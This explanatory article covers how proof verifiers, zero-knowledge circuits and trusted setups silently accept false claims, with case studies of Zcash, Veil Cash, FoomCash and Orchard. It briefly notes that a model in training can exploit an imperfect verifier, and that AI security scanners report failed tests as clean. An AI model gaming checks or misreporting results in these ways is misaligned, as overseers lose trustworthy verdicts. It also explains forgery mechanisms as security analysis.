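# When the Checker Is Wrong: Silent Failures of Proof Verifiers and AI Oversight Tools

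## What a pass/fail certificate says and why a false pass goes unnoticed

A verifier is a program that reads evidence for a claim and outputs "pass" or "fail". Cryptographic protocols, automatic code graders and proof assistants (software for writing mathematical proofs that a machine can check) all contain verifiers. Checking evidence usually takes much less work than producing it, and a working verifier lets people accept results from someone they have no reason to trust. But a verifier can also pass a false claim, and its output is then the same "pass" that a true claim would get.

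Several tools for overseeing AI give pass/fail verdicts. Neural-network verifiers decide whether a network has a stated property, such as that no small change to a given image alters how the network classifies it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest yearly contest between these tools. Cryptographic proofs can show that a model's output came from the promised computation while keeping the model secret, and *zkFuzz* (Takahashi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists verifiable machine learning as one use of the technique. Proof checkers, such as the one inside the proof assistant Lean, accept or reject mathematical proofs, many of which AI systems now write. Test suites run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so they cover only the cases someone thought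 of. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 cases in which a patch passed its functional checks although a security analysis flagged it.

### Soundness and completeness

At a concert hall with an automatic gate, each visitor scans a ticket, and the gate either opens or stays shut. The visitor is the *prover*, who wants a claim accepted and may be dishonest. The claim is that this visitor has paid for tonight's concert. The ticket is the *certificate*, the evidence the prover offers, and the gate is the *verifier*. The *specification* is the precise statement of the claim, and it must settle awkward cases, such as whether a refunded or already used ticket counts.

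A verifier has *soundness* if it never accepts a false claim, and *completeness* if it accepts every true claim from an honest prover. Accepting a forged proof is a *false pass*. Cryptographers relax soundness slightly. Under the definition in *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a sound system may still accept a cheating prover's false claim, provided the probability is negligible.

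A verifier can have one property without the other. A gate that never opens is perfectly sound, and a gate that never closes is perfectly complete. Real tools sit in between, often far to one side. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) describes an experiment in which three million generated programs went through Boogie, a tool that checks programs against their specifications. Boogie passed no incorrect program, but it rejected about 20% of the correct ones. (The first result is weaker than it sounds. Boogie hands its hardest questions to another program, a solver, and solvers of that type have known soundness bugs that randomly generated programs are unlikely to reach.)

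In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used a verifier that is sound but not complete to train a language model to write programs. The verifier v(x, y) returns 1 or 0 for a specification x and a program y. A 1 guarantees that y meets x, but a correct program may also receive a 0. They therefore trained the model only on programs that scored 1, since penalising zeros would sometimes have punished correct work.

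The last term, the *trusted computing base*, means everything that must be correct for a "pass" to be reliable. It comes from computer security. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, applies it to all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. At the concert hall, it includes the scanner, the list of sold tickets, and the lock on the side door. Designers try to keep the trusted computing base small. In Lean, one component, the kernel, decides whether a proof is accepted, and Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, put it at roughly 8,000 lines of code. The search that found the proof can be large and unreliable, because the kernel checks the result.

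Now suppose the gate is faulty. If it rejects valid tickets, their holders will complain within minutes. But someone let in with a forged ticket has every reason to keep quiet, and the log shows only one more admission among thousands. Finding this second fault requires testing the gate with invalid tickets, because a gate that opens for everything would pass a test that used only genuine ones.

### A computation written as equations

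For cryptographic proofs this asymmetry has an exact form, and school algebra is enough to see it.

These proof systems check equations built from addition and multiplication in a *finite field*, a number system with finitely many members, rather than checking the program directly. The numbers 0 to 6 form a finite field if we replace every result with its remainder after division by 7. In this field, 3 · 5 = 15 becomes 1, and 1 − 3 = −2 becomes 5. Because 7 is prime, every number except 0 has an inverse, a number it can be multiplied by to give 1. For example, 3 and 5 are inverses. It also follows that a product is 0 only when one of its factors is 0. Practical systems use the same arithmetic with a far larger prime. The default prime in Circom, a widely used language for writing such equations, has 77 digits.

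A *circuit* is a computation in this form, and each of its equations is a *constraint*. Takahashi and colleagues give the example of y = x⁴. Each constraint can contain only one multiplication of unknowns, so the circuit needs an intermediate value z and two constraints, z = x² and y = z². Modulo 7, the input x = 3 gives z = 2 and y = 4. These values are the *witness*, which the prover fills in and often keeps secret. A valid proof convinces the verifier that the prover knows values satisfying every constraint. It doesn't show how the prover got them, and the prover need not have run the program.

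Testing whether a number is zero is one line in an ordinary programming language. In a circuit it takes some thought, because equations have no "if". Pailoor, Chen and colleagues, in *Automated Detection of Under-Constrained Circuits in Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, use this very test as an example of a translation that existing compilers cannot do automatically, so that the programmer has to write the equations by hand. The standard solution, which appears in the manual page Circom's *Basic Operators*, brings in an extra value called inv:

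> out = 1 − in · inv
>
> in · out = 0

The output should be 1 if the input is zero and 0 if it is not. With both constraints in place, the prover cannot choose the output. If in = 0, the first constraint gives out = 1. If in is anything else, the second constraint forces out = 0. For example, if in = 3 and inv = 5, modulo 7, then out = 1 − 15 = −14, which is 0 modulo 7, and the second constraint holds because 3 · 0 = 0.

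Now delete the second constraint. The prover can keep in = 3 and choose inv = 0, which gives out = 1 − 0 = 1, and the verifier accepts the claim that 3 is zero. The full list of choices for in = 3 is short:

| inv | out = 1 − 3 · inv (mod 7) | 3 · out (mod 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |

The second constraint requires a 0 in the last column, and only inv = 5 gives one. Without that constraint, all seven rows pass, so the prover can obtain any output.

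An honest prover never does this. Its software sets inv to the inverse of the input, or to 0 when the input is 0. When that software runs on the weakened circuit with every possible input, 0 through 6, all seven outputs are correct, just as they are with the full circuit. So a test that uses only honest provers can cover every input and still miss the fault.

Circuits like the weakened one are *under-constrained*, meaning they accept some input-output pair that no run of the program yields. Takahashi and colleagues use this definition, which compares only inputs and outputs. They work through the correct circuit modulo 3 and report that earlier analysis tools had wrongly flagged it. That circuit leaves inv free when in = 0, but this is harmless because out is 1 regardless.

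This definition also catches faults that the older one from Pailoor and colleagues misses, because the older one only looks for two different outputs for one input. In one payment circuit, the program that computes the witness compared the sender's balance with the amount, but no constraint repeated the check. The program stopped with an error when the check failed, but a dishonest prover could skip the program and still satisfy the constraints. Each input had only one possible output, so the older definition would not flag the circuit. Nearly half of the real bugs that Takahashi and colleagues found involved a program that would have stopped in this way.

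### What honest runs can and cannot find

*Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference a dishonest tester makes on four toolchains, the compilers, libraries and provers that turn a program into a cryptographic proof. The method takes two honest runs with different outputs and pairs the input of one with the output of the other. Because the program is deterministic, the claim that this input produces this output must be false, and a correct toolchain has to reject it. The method found 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness.

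They then restored the old versions containing the bugs that developers had since fixed, and ran an earlier tool that relies on valid runs ten times per bug, for up to seven days each time. Four of the bugs were purely missing constraints, and the earlier tool found none of them in forty attempts. The new method found one of the four, in the toolchain of the language Noir, in every attempt, with a median time of 1 hour 21 minutes. So the bug was easy enough to reach, but valid runs gave no sign of it. Among five bugs that had first shown up as crashes, the earlier tool found four in all ten attempts. The odd case was a flipped sign that made one toolchain accept some false witnesses and also reject true ones. The earlier tool found that bug once, when the toolchain rejected a true witness.

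A year earlier, some of the same researchers had tested six *zkVMs*, virtual machines that produce a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) reported eight completeness bugs and three soundness bugs. To look for missing constraints, the researchers deliberately altered the prover to miscalculate and left the verifier unchanged. RISC Zero, a zkVM already audited and in production, then produced a valid proof that the remainder of 7 divided by 5 is 0. The same missing constraint affected every instruction that works on three registers, including division.

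In June 2026 the security firm zkSecurity reviewed Orchard, a payment protocol of the cryptocurrency Zcash, and warned that some places in the underlying library do not link the value the prover computes to the value the constraints govern. Honest software always makes the two agree, so the missing link is "invisible on the happy path". Orchard itself was missing a constraint from 2022 to 2026. The proof assistants Rocq and Lean also turned out in 2026 to accept false theorems.

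Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024 in systems that use short cryptographic proofs. Of these, 124 broke soundness and 14 broke completeness. These counts don't show how often programmers make each kind of error, because most of the reports come from security audits, which concentrate on severe flaws, and users had probably already complained about many of the completeness bugs before an auditor arrived. The two testing projects, which looked for both kinds, found them in much more even numbers.

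It is hard to tell whether anyone has exploited a given flaw. Pailoor and colleagues wrote in 2023 that under-constrained circuits had led to the theft of several million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, but a year later Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on such a system. They added that attacks can be especially hard to detect when the proofs hide the underlying data, as in private payments.

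Neural-network verifiers have no secret witness, but they have the same gap. In the competition, a tool that answers "violated" must supply a counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the property, but one that answers "holds" supplies only the answer. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They can't check a "holds" against the correct answer because, as Ladner and colleagues note, nobody generally knows it in advance. A wrong answer loses 150 points, against 10 gained for a right one, but a wrong "holds" is penalised only if another entrant finds a valid counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by training networks with planted counterexamples, and it found bugs in leading verifiers.

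The dishonest prover can be a model in training, with no plan to deceive. Wilf and colleagues point out that such a model can exploit an imperfect verifier, because training rewards whatever passes. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a page in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

### Where a pass can lose its meaning

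A missing equation is only one way to get a false pass. Six layers separate the question someone wanted answered from the "pass" on the screen, and the zero test can go wrong at any of them.

| Layer | What it covers | A fault in the zero test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The precise statement to be shown | The application needed to know whether an account is closed, and a closed account need not have a balance of zero |
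| Encoding | The translation of that statement into constraints | The author leaves out in · out = 0 |
| Compiler | The software that processes the constraints | The author writes both constraints and the compiler drops one |
| Parameters | The public numbers that prover and verifier share | Someone kept the secret numbers behind them and can forge a proof of anything |
| Verifier program | The code that checks the proof | The code skips a step of the check |
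| Deployment | The system that acts on the verdict | The application accepts a proof about in = 0 where the real input is 3 |

Some proof systems begin with a *trusted setup*, a one-time procedure that generates the public parameters from secret random numbers. The participants must then destroy these numbers, because anyone who still has them can forge proofs. Each circuit has a *verification key* derived from the parameters, and the verifier's result is reliable only if that key is sound.

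Chaliasos and colleagues sort their 141 vulnerabilities into four layers. They count 99 in the circuits, which correspond to the encoding row, 23 in the proof systems' own code, 13 in the surrounding applications, and 6 in compilers and related software. The counts are skewed towards circuits because most of the audit findings came from there, and they exclude the multi-party ceremonies that carry out trusted setups.

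No amount of checking further down repairs the specification. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, its manual notes, but not that the statement is the intended one. AI tools that search software for security holes have the same weakness. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a scanner that tests whether an anonymous visitor can attack a system when the real danger is one logged-in user taking over the rights of another. The scan runs to the end and returns "clean". The paper also describes a failure that belongs to deployment: the scanner cannot reach the database it needs for a test, and records the failed attempt as a clean result. (Its researchers list both as patterns they came across, without having traced them to a line in a particular tool.)

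Even a flawless proof can be misleading in deployment. Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments, lets a user withdraw money with a proof that a matching deposit exists. The proof is still valid if the user submits it again, so a separate check outside the circuit prevents double withdrawals by confirming that nobody has used the same deposit before.

A clean review of one layer therefore gives little assurance about the next. With the flipped sign that Watzinger and colleagues found, the Circom compiler produced correct constraints, but the prover introduced the error when it converted them to its own format. In the Noir bug that took their method 1 hour 21 minutes to find, the compiler's output was also correct, and the proving software lost constraints afterwards. An auditor could have read both circuits line by line and found nothing wrong.

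## Trusted setups that failed: Zcash in 2018, Veil Cash and FoomCash in 2026

Even with correct constraints and a compiler that keeps all of them, a verifier needs public numbers to check a proof against. The cryptocurrency projects Zcash, Veil Cash and FoomCash got these numbers from trusted setups. Zcash's setup published more numbers than it should have, and the other two projects never finished theirs. There is no sign that anyone kept the secret numbers behind these setups, which is the best-known danger of a trusted setup and one that designers have worked hard to prevent.

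### Why a setup needs a secret

The proof systems in this section combine all the constraints into one equation between polynomials, so the verifier doesn't have to read the whole witness, as it would if it checked the constraints one by one. *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK* (Parno, 2015) describes the encoding, and the earlier circuit for y = x⁴ is small enough to illustrate it.

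Modulo 7, the values x = 3, z = 2 and y = 4 satisfy its constraints, x · x = z and z · z = y. Assign the first constraint to position X = 1 and the second to position X = 2. The left-hand factors are then 3 at position 1 and 2 at position 2, and the polynomial 4 − X takes exactly these values. The right-hand factors are the same. The products should be 2 and 4, which are the values of 2X. Multiplying the factors and subtracting the product gives a polynomial p:

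> p(X) = (4 − X)(4 − X) − 2X = X² − 10X + 16

At each position, p is zero exactly when the constraint there holds. So both constraints hold exactly when p = h · t for some polynomial h, where t(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2). Here h is 1, because t multiplies out to X² − 3X + 2, which equals p modulo 7.

Now suppose the prover claims that y = 5. The products become 2 and 5, and p becomes X² + 3X + 3. Then p(2) is 6 instead of 0, so no polynomial h satisfies the equation.

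The verifier tests the equation at one random point instead of comparing whole polynomials. This works because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so in a field as large as Circom's, a false equation almost never holds at a random point. But the prover must not know the point beforehand. For the false claim y = 5, choosing h = 4 makes both sides equal 3 at X = 4, although they differ at X = 5. A prover who knew that the verifier would test X = 4 could therefore pass with the false claim. *Private, Outsourced Client Input Validation for Web Services Using Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the same reason for hiding the point.

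The setup therefore publishes the evaluation point in disguise, using an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a fixed point G on the curve by a number s takes little work, but on a strong curve nobody can feasibly recover s from G and sG. The setup picks a random s and publishes G, sG, s²G and so on up to a maximum power. A prover can add multiples of these to compute the disguised value at s of any polynomial up to that degree, without learning s.

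Cryptographers call secrets like s "toxic waste". The security firm Fox-IT notes that on a blockchain, anyone who kept them could counterfeit money unnoticed. Groth16, a proof system that Zcash, Veil Cash and FoomCash all came to use, has five such secrets, which *Bionetta* (2025) lists as α, β, γ, δ and τ. The secret point is τ (tau).

The disguise is only as good as the curve. On 6 December 2026, as Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reported, the foundation that supports the Ethereum blockchain urged users of Tornado Cash to withdraw their money. Its researchers had concluded that BN254, the curve behind Tornado Cash's proofs, is open to attack with today's computers. They didn't disclose the weakness or the cost of an attack. Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time, according to White, in *Assume it's cooked*, and nobody can change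 its contracts, the programs on the blockchain that hold the money. If the attack recovers hidden numbers, then even a perfectly run setup on this curve no longer protects anything. (Veil Cash and FoomCash used BN254 too, but their failures had nothing to do with the curve.)

### What a ceremony does

If one person ran the setup, everyone else would have to trust that they had deleted the secrets. Projects avoid this with a *multi-party ceremony*, in which participants take turns. Each one picks a random number, multiplies it into the disguised secret, passes the result on, and deletes the number. The final secret is the product of all the contributions, and nobody sees it undisguised.

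One honest participant is enough to keep the final secret hidden. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 7 and two of three participants collude. They contribute 3 and 5, whose product is 15, or 1 modulo 7. If the third participant picks a number from 1 to 6 at random and deletes it, the final secret is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, so the colluders know no more about it than a stranger does. The same is true if ninety-nine of a hundred participants collude.

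*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) points out that once one honest contributor has deleted their share, the system needs no further trust in anyone. It also reports that the ceremony for Sapling, Zcash's 2018 upgrade, drew more than 90 contributors over six weeks. NCC Group audited parts of that ceremony, according to its *security considerations of zk snark parameter multi party computation*.

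Groth16 ceremonies have two phases. The first, called *Powers of Tau*, produces the disguised powers of the secret point. These powers depend on the maximum size of a circuit but not on what it computes, so many projects can share them. The instructions for iden3's *snarkjs*, a widely used tool for creating keys and proofs, link to a ready-made first phase with 54 contributions, large enough for circuits of about 268 million constraints. The organisers closed it with a *random beacon*, a number derived from public data that nobody could have known in advance, such as closing stock prices on a future date.

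The second phase is specific to one circuit, so developers have to run it again if they change the circuit. It combines the shared powers with the circuit's polynomials and produces two keys, one for the prover and one for the verifier. Participants again take turns, this time randomising δ. In the authorship system, the proving key is 27.4 megabytes and the verification key is 1.1 kilobytes.

PLONK, a later design, uses only the shared first phase of the setup, and systems built on *zk-STARKs* need no setup. But *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) notes that zk-STARK verification time grows with the size of the computation, whereas Groth16 and PLONK proofs take constant time to verify.

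### Zcash: the setup published too much

Zcash lets users make payments that hide the sender, the receiver and the amount. Each hidden payment comes with a proof that, among other things, the sender isn't creating money. The first version of Zcash, Sprout, used a proof system called BCTV14, named for Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza and the year 2014. BCTV14 was a modified version of an earlier proof system, Pinocchio.

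In both systems, the verifier computes part of the proof equation from the public input, which contains the claim being proved. The prover supplies another part, which should depend only on the witness. To enforce this, the setup publishes two versions of each building block the prover may use, the original and a copy multiplied by a secret number. The prover must submit a total from each version, and the verifier checks that the two match. Since nobody knows the secret number, a prover can't make a matching total from blocks that lack a second version.

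Pinocchio omits one number from each public-input block, but BCTV14's setup published it. A prover could then mix public-input material into the part meant to depend only on the witness, and the two totals would still match. Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, showed that anyone with a valid proof for one public input could turn it into a valid proof for any other, which in Zcash allowed unlimited counterfeiting. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-7167 Detail* (2019) calls the extra numbers "bypass elements".

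The ceremony itself had done its job. The secrets stayed secret, and the participants had computed what the published construction told them to compute.

Ariel Gabizon, then an engineer at the company behind Zcash, noticed the mistake on 1 March 2018. *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019) names the four people who knew of it before the repair: Gabizon, his colleague Sean Bowe, the chief executive Zooko Wilcox, and Wilcox's brother Nathan. The company took the ceremony's transcript off the internet and kept a backup offline. Honest provers and verifiers never use the surplus elements, so a forger would have had to get them from the transcript.

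The company fixed the flaw on 28 October 2018 with Sapling, an upgrade it had already planned. Sapling replaced BCTV14 with Groth16, and outsiders did not know that this change also fixed a flaw. On 13 November the company alerted two other affected cryptocurrency projects, Komodo and Horizen. According to a forum post, *The infinite inflation glitch*, the company told them that a flaw existed and recommended Groth16, but gave no specifics. Both projects had patched their code by the time the company disclosed the flaw publicly on 5 February 2019.

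Smaller projects got no warning. Bitcoin Private, whose coins were worth $18 million in total, was apparently still vulnerable on the day of the announcement. Wilcox told Hackett that the company didn't want to inform more parties until most of the money at risk was safe. Bowe said there had been no responsible way to tell Bitcoin Private, which was already under suspicion because someone had secretly created coins for themselves at its launch.

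The company believed that no one had used the flaw, though it conceded that it could not be certain. Very few people understood the cryptography well enough to find the flaw, the company had seen no unusually large transfers, and hardly anyone had accessed the transcript before its removal. This evidence is all circumstantial. A careful forger would have avoided large transfers, and one download of the transcript would have been enough. The proofs on the blockchain couldn't settle the matter because they hide the amounts. The remaining check is turnstile accounting, which compares the money entering and leaving the hidden pool, but it reveals counterfeiting only once more has come out than went in.

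### How the flaw survived in a published construction

BCTV14 had been public for about four years when Gabizon found the flaw, and several research groups had built on it. Parno, who helped design Pinocchio, had already shown in 2015 that BCTV14's modified version of it accepted false statements for a different reason.

The modified protocol reduced the verifier's work by having the prover compute terms that Pinocchio's verifier had computed itself. According to a lemma, this was safe as long as certain polynomials were all different. In fact they have to be independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. The polynomials 3X and 4X, for example, are different but not independent. Parno confirmed on a small circuit that libsnark, a software library that implements the protocol, accepted a wrong result.

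The lemma had no proof. The protocol appeared only in a longer technical report, not in the peer-reviewed conference paper that later work usually cited.

Parno's note prints the two protocols side by side and highlights the changes. The highlighted items include the second versions of the building blocks, which Pinocchio publishes only for internal values and the modified protocol publishes for all values, including the public ones. Some of these are the elements that Gabizon identified as fatal three years later. The note was about another flaw and doesn't discuss them. Its proposed remedies either keep the modified protocol's published elements or return to the original Pinocchio.

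*The infinite inflation glitch* attributes the flaw to the lack of a full security proof, and the history supports this. A proof has to account for everything the attacker can see, including numbers that the protocol never uses and that someone implementing or testing it can ignore. Some programmers left these numbers out, and their implementations turned out to be secure. Gabizon's note finally supplied a proof for the protocol without them. The proof holds in an idealised model of the attacker and requires the circuit's polynomials to satisfy an extra algebraic condition.

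### The Groth16 equation

A Groth16 proof consists of three curve points, A, B and C. The verifier accepts it if one equation holds:

> e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(V, γ) · e(C, δ)

Here α, β, γ and δ stand for the disguised secrets in the verification key, and e is a *pairing*, a function that takes two curve points and returns a value in another group. Because e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab), the verifier can multiply two hidden numbers and compare the result with other such products without learning any of the numbers. This allows it to test an equation like p = h · t at a point nobody knows.

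The verifier computes V from the public inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, using further points from the key:

> V = IC₀ + x₁ · IC₁ + x₂ · IC₂ + …

zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains the terms with a circuit for the claim "I know two numbers whose product is c". This circuit has one public input, c, so V is IC₀ + c · IC₁.

| Term | Where it comes from | What it does |
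| --- | --- | --- |
| e(A, B) | The prover | Encodes the prover's knowledge of a witness |
| e(α, β) | The setup | Ties the proof to this circuit |
| e(V, γ) | V from the verifier, γ from the setup | Ties the proof to the public inputs, and so to the claim |
| e(C, δ) | C from the prover, δ from the setup | Ties the rest of the proof to the setup |

The verifier computes V, and the prover chooses C. The equation is sound only if the prover can't use C to cancel V's contribution, so γ and δ must be different and unrelated.

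When snarkjs creates the keys for a new circuit, it sets γ and δ to the same placeholder, a standard point on the curve. Each contribution to the second phase then multiplies δ by a random number. The code that zkSecurity quotes shows that γ keeps its placeholder value even in a properly run ceremony, so a single contribution makes the two differ. Veil Cash and FoomCash deployed their verifiers without any second-phase contribution. With γ and δ equal, the verification equation did not separate the verifier's term from the prover's, so it did not bind the proof to the claim.

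Deposits and withdrawals worked normally for honest users from the first day, because their proofs satisfy the equation whether or not γ and δ are equal. The snarkjs instructions include a warning, marked "IMPORTANT", that the initial key is unsafe and needs at least one contribution before use in production, but the program still exported a verifier from that key.

### Veil Cash and FoomCash: losses and rescues

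Veil Cash was a small copy of Tornado Cash on Base, a blockchain connected to Ethereum. On 20 or 21 February 2026, someone withdrew 0.1 ETH from one of its pools 29 times in a single transaction without having deposited anything. This emptied the pool of 2.9 ETH, worth about $5,700 according to the data site DefiLlama. Rekt's *Default Settings* (2026), an anonymous article on a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, reports that the security firm Decurity then moved 2.025 ETH out of the remaining pools and returned it to the project. The attacker later returned the 2.9 ETH, for unknown reasons.

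FoomCash, a lottery running on both Ethereum and Base, had the same fault and far more money. On 26 February, *white-hat* hackers, who break into a system in order to protect it or to claim an advertised reward, took more than 99.9% of the lottery's tokens on each chain. Decurity emptied the Ethereum side and returned $1.84 million within hours. A researcher known as duha emptied the Base side and kept about $320,000 as a bounty. (duha belongs to zkSecurity's team, so the firm's account of the events is partly an account of its own work.)

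Estimates of the total vary considerably. zkSecurity gives about $1.4 million in one place and $1.5 million in another. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) counts more than $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base. An early alert from the security firm CertiK gave $1.8 million, and Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) gives $2.26 million, the sum of the returned money, the bounty and a $100,000 fee that FoomCash paid Decurity. The estimates probably differ partly because they use different token prices, since the funds taken were about 24 trillion of FoomCash's own tokens. The project's own figures are also inconsistent. It described the $1.84 million as 90% of the Ethereum funds, but if Decurity kept only the fee, the share would be about 95%.

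On 27 June 2025, FoomCash offered tokens worth about $500,000 to anyone whose code could take them, with no other conditions. Nobody claimed the bounty for eight months, although the faulty verifier was public the whole time. duha claimed it within a week of the Veil Cash attack, after a public write-up had explained the verifier flaw, which suggests that a reward does little if nobody thinks to look at the right component. FoomCash later asked for 90% back, then relented.

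zkSecurity describes the two cases as the first known exploits against live systems of this kind. They are odd examples of theft, since the only attacker without a declared good purpose gave the money back. Still, they show that a forged proof can empty a working system, and both projects were lucky in who got there first.

Afterwards the software company Dedaub scanned many Ethereum-compatible blockchains for contracts that store the same curve point twice. It found a few verifiers with the fault, none with significant recent activity or money. A search of public code found more copies, including a teaching version of Tornado Cash with 248 stars on GitHub. In March 2026 a contributor proposed a change that would stop snarkjs from exporting a verification key in which γ and δ are equal, and make it reject every proof checked against such a key. The change would not affect contracts already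 on a blockchain.

### One flaw for experts, one that anyone could see

In both failures, the public parameters were faulty and the verifier's code worked as intended. The Zcash flaw was harder to find. The Zcash elements were in a public transcript, but they looked harmless unless the reader understood why Pinocchio had left them out, and specialists had studied the construction for years without seeing the problem. At Veil Cash and FoomCash, two entries in a public verification key were identical. Someone who knew that they should differ could have found the fault by comparing them, and once Dedaub knew what to look for, it could search whole blockchains automatically.

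The FoomCash fault lasted for at least eight months, and no one was clearly responsible for checking for it. Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil Cash, but according to Rekt, the audit did not cover the verifier contract. FoomCash had no public audit. zkSecurity admitted that the same thing could have happened to one of its own clients, because auditors often don't get to see the deployment. It said it would insist on reviewing deployment code and scripts from then on.

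The difference also affected how long the flaws could stay secret. Zcash's developers limited knowledge of their flaw to four people for almost eight months, which worked because an outsider was unlikely to rediscover it. The attack on Veil Cash left a public record of the method. FoomCash had less than a week to react, and its social media accounts had been inactive since about November 2025.

### The cost of checking a ceremony

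Outsiders can use a ceremony's transcript to confirm that each contribution correctly builds on the one before, but this can be slow. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) cites an estimate by the protocol's designers, Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, that verifying a single update could take 55 minutes for a circuit with 2²¹ (about two million) multiplications. At that rate, a chain of 54 updates would take about two days to verify.

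The designers didn't expect ordinary users to do this, and left it to the ceremony's coordinator and anyone else who wished to verify the transcript afterwards. Baghery argues that this isn't enough, and describes simple attacks that become possible unless either every user or every participant verifies the final parameters. If everyone leaves the check to the coordinator, they are again trusting one party, which the ceremony was supposed to make unnecessary. He also offers a faster method that combines many of the checks into one, which makes verification practical even for large ceremonies. If the combined check fails, a recursive search finds the participants responsible.

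A user who has verified the parameters must also be sure that the software uses them. The authorship system's designers propose publishing hashes of the transcript (short fingerprints that change if anyone alters it) and building the verification key into the programs that provers and verifiers run.

None of these checks would have caught the Zcash flaw. Even if every contribution were correct, the transcript would still contain the surplus elements, because the construction specified them. Veil Cash and FoomCash had no second-phase contributions to verify, so the useful check was to compare two points.

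## The missing constraint in Zcash's Orchard circuit, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022 Zcash opened Orchard, a new pool for private transactions, whose proof system, Halo 2, needs no trusted setup. But a Halo 2 proof shows only that the circuit's constraints are met, and Orchard's circuit lacked a necessary one. Until June 2026, a dishonest prover could have spent the same money several times.

### What the circuit has to establish

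Someone who receives money in Orchard gets a *note*, a record of the amount and the recipient's address. The blockchain stores only a commitment to the note, a value that fixes the note's contents without revealing them. To spend the note, its owner produces a proof that they own it and that the payment's amounts balance. The computers that run the network verify this proof.

They also need to know that the owner hasn't spent the note before. Bitcoin users can see which coins have been spent, but nobody can see which note an Orchard payment uses. The spender therefore publishes a *nullifier*, a number computed from the note and one of the owner's secret keys. The network keeps a list of nullifiers and rejects any payment that repeats one. This prevents double spending only if the circuit guarantees that each note has exactly one valid nullifier.

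As BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) explains, the guarantee depends on a chain of values:

| Value | Role | What ties it to the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g_d | A curve point that the recipient's address determines | The note contains the address |
| pk_d | A second curve point, part of the address | The note contains the address |
| ivk | The viewing key, which identifies incoming payments | pk_d must equal [ivk] g_d |
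| nk | The secret key behind the nullifier | ivk must be a commitment to ak, nk and a random number |
| ak | The key that authorises spending | The same commitment |

Here [ivk] g_d means the sum of ivk copies of the point g_d. Only one ivk fits the two points in the address, and nobody can feasibly find a second nk that leads to the same ivk. So the note determines ivk, ivk determines nk, and nk and the note together determine the nullifier.

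### A multiplication of the wrong point

The viewing key is a number with dozens of digits, so adding up the copies one at a time is out of the question. The circuit uses a method called double-and-add. In its simplest form, this goes through the multiplier's binary digits from left to right, doubles a running total at each new digit, and adds the base point whenever the digit is 1. The number 5 is 101 in binary. With numbers modulo 7 standing in for curve points, multiplication by 5 looks like this for two different bases:

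| Step | Base 3 | Base 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start with the base (digit 1) | 3 | 5 |
| Double (digit 0) | 6 | 3 |
| Double (digit 1) | 5 | 6 |
| Add the base | 1 | 4 |

Both columns are correct, since modulo 7, 5 · 3 = 15 is 1 and 5 · 5 = 25 is 4. But only the column with base 3 supports a claim about 5 · 3.

Orchard's circuit checked the arithmetic at every step and required the loop to use the same base point throughout, but no constraint required that point to be g_d. According to OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the error was in the middle stage of the multiplication. The code there wrote the base point into the circuit as a private input and did not link it to anything outside the loop. A dishonest prover could therefore choose whichever base point gave the desired result, just as choosing base 5 gives 4 in the table.

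The condition pk_d = [ivk] g_d then no longer restricted ivk. A false nk leads to a false ivk, which should have made this condition fail, but a prover could satisfy the condition anyway. Each false nk gives the note another nullifier. The network would find none of these nullifiers on its list, so it would treat one note as several.

Theft was possible too, because the same chain protects ak. Someone who knew a note's contents could have authorised spending it with their own key. In OSV's example, a user keeps the spending keys on a separate hardware device. An attacker who broke into the linked software wallet could have taken the money without access to the device.

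The developers made a small repair, using Halo 2's copy_advice function for the base point in the first step of the loop. The library's assign_advice function only writes a value into the circuit, while copy_advice also constrains that value to equal a value elsewhere in the circuit. Because the circuit already required every step to use the same base point, this tied all of them to g_d.

The extra constraint changed the circuit's verification key, so Zcash's software now has two keys for Orchard. It labels the key for proofs made before the repair "insecure", but it must still accept those proofs because four years of payments depend on them. A forged proof from that period would therefore still pass today.

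### Why audits and tests missed it

Orchard had professional reviews from the start. *Audits and Historical Issues*, a guide to Halo 2's security record, lists two from 2022, one of the Orchard code by Least Authority and one of the circuit by QEDIT.

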